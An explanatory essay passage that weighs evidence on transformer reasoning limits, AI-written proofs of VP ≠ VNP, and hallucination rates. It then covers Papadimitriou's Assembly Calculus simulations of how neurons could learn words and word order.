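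When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves solve the puzzle. Impossible puzzles don't explain every failure in Apple's experiment, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves, but solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing examples might be rarer in its training data.

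None of this follows from the theorems about transformers, because a model that has written down the current position needs only a little computation to find the next Hanoi move. Small error rates are a more likely cause, since a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 255 moves in only about 8% of attempts. This explanation is still incomplete, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. All the models in the Apple experiment and in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' follow-up date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle size at which they failed is weak evidence about models of late 2026.

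### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Much longer chains of reasoning are now possible. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explained the result the next day in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products. The determinant is the same sum with some signs changed, and efficient algorithms can compute it.

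The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. In Anthropic's version, the number of additions and multiplications for an n × n table must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which is faster than any power of n. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. They are lower bounds, which Peng and colleagues described in 2024 as "rare and hard to come by".

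A model writes a proof over thousands of passes through its layers, so a limit on one pass does not rule out this achievement. Lean can also reject a faulty step and let the system try again, whereas a single wrong move ruins a Hanoi solution. The theorems concern whether a model can answer every question of a certain type, which one successful proof does not require. The achievement therefore does not contradict the theorems, but it is strong evidence against the broader claim that language models cannot reason through many dependent steps.

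### Hallucination and guessing

Peng and colleagues presented composition as a possible root cause of hallucination, but they also described a cause unrelated to composition. A language model must produce a next token even when no candidate is clearly the best, and one bad choice can lead to others. Training the model to output "I don't know" can reduce the harm.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In November 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

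If both models are transformers, as most LLMs are, their shared architecture cannot explain the gap. It more likely comes from how each company trained its model to weigh the chance of a right answer against the risk of a wrong one. Architecture may still contribute to hallucinations, but a model can avoid many of them, without architectural changes, by declining to answer when it is unsure.

A model can get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, so the rates do not measure composition. A model that declined every question would score 0% even if it could not combine two facts. To test composition, researchers must first check that the model knows each fact separately, then count its errors when it has to combine them. Peng and colleagues' appendix mixes the two abilities. On the questions about Alice's age and Aig's grandchildren, the correct response was that there was not enough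 information, but all three models answered yes.

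## Simulated neurons that learn language

The brain also handles language with a network of simple units, and Papadimitriou wants to know how. Since 2020, he has stated the problem in his talks and papers using a 2018 remark by the neuroscientist Richard Axel that neuroscience had no "logic" for how neural activity becomes thought and action. Papadimitriou looks for a small set of operations that real neurons could plausibly carry out, then tests in simulation whether those operations are enough to produce language. His 2024 Simons talk on language acquisition is part of this work.

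### Evidence from listeners' brains

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Neurons are slow compared with computer chips: according to Papadimitriou's 2021 slides, *Language, Computation, and the Brain*, they fire about 50 times a second, while language arrives at about four syllables a second. Each neuron therefore has time for about a dozen spikes (50 ÷ 4 = 12.5) while the brain recognises a short word and fits it into its sentence.

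The figure of four per second comes from an experiment by David Poeppel and others, in which volunteers listened to one-syllable words at a steady rate. When the words were unconnected, as in "ship hill give true", brain activity followed them at four cycles per second. When the words formed sentences, such as "bad cats eat fish", brain activity also showed rhythms at two cycles per second, the rate of the two-word phrases, and at one per second, the rate of the sentences.

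Papadimitriou interprets the slower rhythms as signs that the brain is building a tree, in which words join into phrases and phrases into a sentence. The sound had no such rhythms, and English speakers who knew no Chinese did not show them when listening to Chinese sentences, so the rhythms must depend on knowing the language. But they may not depend on trees. *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking* points out that brain activity also follows regular sequences of particular types of word, and in a run of sentences like "bad cats eat fish" an adjective arrives exactly once a second.

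Other experiments suggest where the brain processes phrases and sentences. In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, Frankland and Greene (2015) used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Different areas responded to "truck" in "the ball hit the truck" and "the truck hit the ball". As Papadimitriou's slides note, the area for the first sentence also responded to "the truck was hit by the ball". It therefore seems to register the truck's role, wherever the word appears in the sentence. Further forward, in Broca's area, activity increases when a phrase or sentence is completed, as in "ship sunk", but not for a pair like "hill ship". *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*, a study of patients with electrodes in their brains, also found that activity in temporal and frontal regions tracked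 phrases and sentences, while activity in the primary auditory cortex mainly tracked syllables.

### One cycle of the Assembly Calculus

*Brain computation by assemblies of neurons* (Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Assembly Calculus, a mathematical model of how groups of neurons could do such work. The model divides the brain into areas, each with n excitatory neurons, whose spikes make other neurons more likely to fire. Any two neurons in the same area, or in certain pairs of areas, have a small probability p of being connected by a synapse. Each synapse has a weight that starts at 1.

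Time advances in steps of about 20 milliseconds, by the estimate of Mitropolsky, Ejaz and colleagues (2022), in *Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain*. In each step, three things happen:

1. Every neuron adds up the weights of its synapses from neurons that fired in the previous step.
2. In each area, the k neurons with the highest totals fire. This stands for inhibition, in which other neurons suppress the rest of the area.
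3. If a neuron fired in the previous step and its target fires now, the weight of the synapse between them grows by a factor of 1 + β. This is Hebbian plasticity, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

Suppose 30 neurons in area A fire and p is 0.1. A neuron in area B then receives three inputs on average, but some receive more by chance. If B has 1,000 neurons, about 26 will receive seven or more. With k = 30, those 26 fire, along with a few that receive six.

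If the same 30 neurons in A keep firing and β is 0.1, a synapse used five times grows by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. A neuron in B that has seven synapses from A and fired every time now receives a total input of about 11.3 from A. A neuron with six synapses that never fired still receives 6, so it is unlikely to catch up.

From the second step on, the neurons firing in B also excite one another, which changes the set that fires. Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated that about half of the first set fires again in the second step. After about ten steps, the set settles into an assembly, a group of neurons with unusually many and unusually strong connections to one another. Making an assembly in B by repeatedly firing one in A is called projection, and from then on the assembly in B fires whenever the one in A does. Firing fewer than half of an assembly's neurons can set off nearly all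 the rest.

Ten steps fit within the dozen spikes available for a word, but only if synapses change that fast. Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledged that few models include plasticity that works in under a second, and that most researchers treat assemblies as fairly stable. They conjectured that the brain can form and modify assemblies four times a second. The fixed time steps are a less serious simplification. Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020), in *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain*, used more realistic spiking neurons and found that assemblies for structure could still form and attach to assemblies for content.

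### Building a sentence

Trees require an operation called merge. Two assemblies in different areas fire together, and a new assembly forms in a third area with strong connections to and from both. Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed that a speaker might prepare "The boy kicks the ball" as follows:

1. The brain finds the assemblies for "kick", "boy" and "ball" in its store of words.
2. It projects them into separate areas for the verb, the subject and the object, with connections running both ways.
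3. It merges the verb and object into an assembly for "kicks the ball", in one part of Broca's area.
4. It merges that assembly with the subject, in another part of Broca's area, to represent the whole sentence.

To say the sentence, the brain fires the last assembly, which sets off the others until the words fire in the right order. The plan matches the experiments on "truck" and on Broca's area, but this is weak confirmation because Papadimitriou and colleagues designed the plan with those experiments in mind. It also assumes that the brain can find the right words and knows their order. The model needs commands that open and close areas, which the researchers admitted have less biological support than projection or merge.

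Understanding a sentence means building the tree from words as they arrive. *A Biologically Plausible Parser* (Mitropolsky, Collins and Papadimitriou, 2021) did this by giving each word's assembly a list of areas to open or close when it fires. Together these lists amount to a grammar, which the researchers wrote themselves. The parser handled a 19-word sentence in which "the young couple in the next house" saw a suspect's car, but not the same sentence with "who live" added after "couple". The 2022 paper on center-embedding extended the theory to clauses inside clauses.

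In his 2023 slide set *how does the brain make language?*, Papadimitriou says the parser needs 20 to 25 spikes per word, or 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. Poeppel's listeners had a quarter of a second per word, so the parser takes about twice as long as Papadimitriou's own estimate allows. He called the speed realistic, and it is at least the right order of magnitude.

### Learning words from scenes

A parser with a handwritten grammar does not explain how a child acquires grammar. In *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ* (2023), Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou built a simulation that learned nouns, verbs and their meanings. Their 2025 simulation also learned word order and could produce new sentences. It uses six principles: excitatory neurons, brain areas, random synapses, Hebbian plasticity, inhibition within areas, and inhibition between areas.

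Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou call the starting state a blank slate, but much of the system is in place before training:

| Areas | What their assemblies represent | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| PHON | The sound of each word | Supplied |
| VISUAL, MOTOR | Objects and actions | Supplied |
| Up to ten context areas | Smells, places, emotions and so on | Supplied |
| LEX1, LEX2 | Nouns and verbs | Empty |
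| Role areas | Who did what to whom in a scene | Supplied with each scene |
| SUBJ, VERB, OBJ | Parts of a sentence | Empty |
| MOOD | Statement, question and so on | Supplied |

In the first experiment, the simulation received random two-word sentences such as "cat jumps". The assemblies for the sight of a cat and the action of jumping both fired throughout the sentence, so the learner could not tell from one sentence which word named the animal. Word order did not reveal it either, because some languages, such as English, put the subject first and others, such as Irish, put the verb first.

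The model could distinguish nouns from verbs over many sentences, because "dog" always comes with the sight of a dog but with different actions. LEX1 has strong connections to VISUAL, so it receives nearly the same input whenever "dog" occurs, and a stable assembly forms there. LEX2 has strong connections to MOTOR, where the activity keeps changing. After "dog" had occurred with seven verbs, the set of neurons it activated was 30% stable in LEX2, compared with 100% in LEX1. The pattern is reversed for verbs.

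The number of sentences needed for learning grew roughly in proportion to the vocabulary, at about ten sentences per word. A vocabulary of 20 words would need about 200 sentences, with each word occurring about 20 times. By the end of training, every word had a stable assembly in the correct area, and the simulation could go from the sight of a dog to the sound of the word "dog" and back. Adding sentences with two nouns, such as "the boy pushes the train", did not impair learning as long as they made up at most about half the total.

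These figures can't be fairly compared with the far larger amounts of text used to train an LLM, because the simulation receives a clean representation of the right scene with every sentence, whereas an LLM can learn from text alone. The simulation also starts with two word areas that are wired differently, so it learns which words are nouns and which are verbs, but not that there are two kinds of word.

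### Learning word order

In the second experiment, the simulation also received the roles in each scene: the agent, the action and, in some sentences, the patient (the person or thing acted on). Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou argue that all primates can probably work out these roles without language. They cite a 1970 study of people with damage to Broca's area, who easily chose the right picture for "the lion chases the deer" but struggled with "the lion chases the tiger", where knowledge of animals does not indicate which one is chasing the other.

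As the words arrive, plasticity links each part of the sentence to the role that follows. In English, the assembly for a statement becomes linked to the agent. The agent activates SUBJ, SUBJ becomes linked to the action, and so on to the patient. When the model produces a sentence, a trigger briefly silences all the role areas. When they reopen, the area with the strongest input fires and determines the next word.

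The tests covered all six possible orders of subject, verb and object. In this simulation a language is little more than a word order, because its words are arbitrary assemblies, so English and Chinese, which have the same basic order, would barely differ. The simulation passed if it correctly produced two sentences that the researchers had kept out of its training, one with an object and one without. It learned several orders at once for different moods, such as statements and questions, though the fourth and fifth moods were harder.

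The simulation needed many more sentences to learn word orders that start with the object. If fewer than half of the training sentences had an object, it could not learn object–subject–verb, object–verb–subject or verb–object–subject, however much input it received. For the object-first orders, a likely reason is that a sentence without an object has to start with a different role, so training links the mood assembly to two competing first roles.

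Those three orders are also the rarest in the world's languages. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou suggest that a brain organised like their simulation would explain why. The match is interesting, but linguists already knew these orders were rare, and other learning systems might also have trouble learning them. Some children do learn languages with these orders, so they must either hear mostly sentences with objects or learn by some other mechanism. About 17% of languages in the atlas that Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou used have no fixed order, and the simulation does not yet cover them.

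It also leaves out speech sounds, adjectives, words like "the", and abstract words such as "bravery". Its creators list next-word prediction, the task on which developers train LLMs, as a future challenge. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) has since used the Assembly Calculus to divide speech into segments and classify its sounds. Combining this with learning words and grammar would be a harder test, because the sound assemblies would no longer be free of errors.

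### A mechanism that works, or the brain's mechanism?

Papadimitriou has described the status of this work in different ways. In June 2020 he asked whether neuroscientists would look for evidence for or against his theory, and Medical Xpress (2020) reported that his team was planning fMRI experiments on language with researchers at the City University of New York. In his ICASSP slides from June 2023, he raised the question of how he would test the parser on humans and answered that he would not, because it was a proof of concept and not a theory. The 2025 paper calls the language system a concrete hypothesis that could generate testable predictions.

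The 2023 description fits the evidence better. The simulation shows that a mechanism built from familiar parts can learn some basics of language, which counts against the idea that these basics require a special kind of neuron or gene. But other mechanisms may work equally well. Papadimitriou mentions two ways of learning word order in his slides, and if both succeed, we still won't know which one the brain uses. *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026) likewise distinguishes between showing that known neural processes are sufficient for the computation it simulates and showing that the brain performs it.

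Experiments could narrow the possibilities. If the simulation is right about nouns, hearing "dog" repeatedly should produce a stable firing pattern in one word area and a shifting one in another. If synapses in the relevant areas cannot change within a fraction of a second, the brain cannot build new assemblies for each sentence as the 2020 paper proposed.

### The case for brain-like AI

Papadimitriou also sees the work as a possible route to better AI. In his ICASSP slides, he proposes complementing existing AI with a "more brain-like, less artificial" kind, such as one without backpropagation. A Hebbian synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, so it does not need the error signals that backpropagation sends through a network. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou also say that nobody has observed backpropagation in an animal brain.

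In the slides, Papadimitriou motivates the proposal with a list ChatGPT gave in December 2022 of areas where AI lagged behind brains: connection to the physical world, inventiveness, continual learning, emotional and social intelligence, and energy use. His other 2023 slide set has a different list, also attributed to ChatGPT, that includes language, common sense and creative problem-solving. A chatbot's answers are poor evidence about AI's weaknesses, and both lists describe the AI of 2022 and 2023.

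Continual learning and energy use are more promising arguments for Papadimitriou's approach. A Hebbian network can keep changing as it runs, and he compares his simulations to neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons. These advantages are still hypothetical, because the 2025 paper does not measure energy use, test whether new words damage old ones, or compare the simulation with an LLM on the same task. Learning without backpropagation makes the system more like a brain, but not necessarily more capable. Papadimitriou ended both talks by asking whether this was a useful path for AI. The 2025 paper suggests using LLMs to help simulated brains acquire harder parts of language.

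### Comparing language models with brain activity

Even artificial networks that learn by backpropagation can resemble the brain in another way. Researchers scan people as they read sentences, give the same sentences to a network, and look for a formula that predicts the brain activity from the network's internal numbers. Neuroscience News' *More Than Words* describes a study in which InferSent, a Facebook model that represents each sentence as a whole, predicted patterns of fMRI activity related to sentence meaning. InferSent is older and much simpler than today's LLMs, but researchers have since made similar comparisons with LLMs.

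A successful prediction means that the network and the brain represent some of the same information, but they may compute it differently. Mercury and electronic thermometers agree because both respond to temperature, although one relies on an expanding liquid and the other on an electrical signal. Similarly, a network and a reader may both register who hit whom, the network using attention heads and the reader using something like assemblies.

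fMRI is also a blunt tool for telling such mechanisms apart. It measures blood flow over seconds, in patches of tissue that contain huge numbers of neurons, while the Assembly Calculus makes claims about which neurons fire in steps of 20 milliseconds. Testing those claims would require recordings from many individual neurons as a person listens to or produces a sentence.
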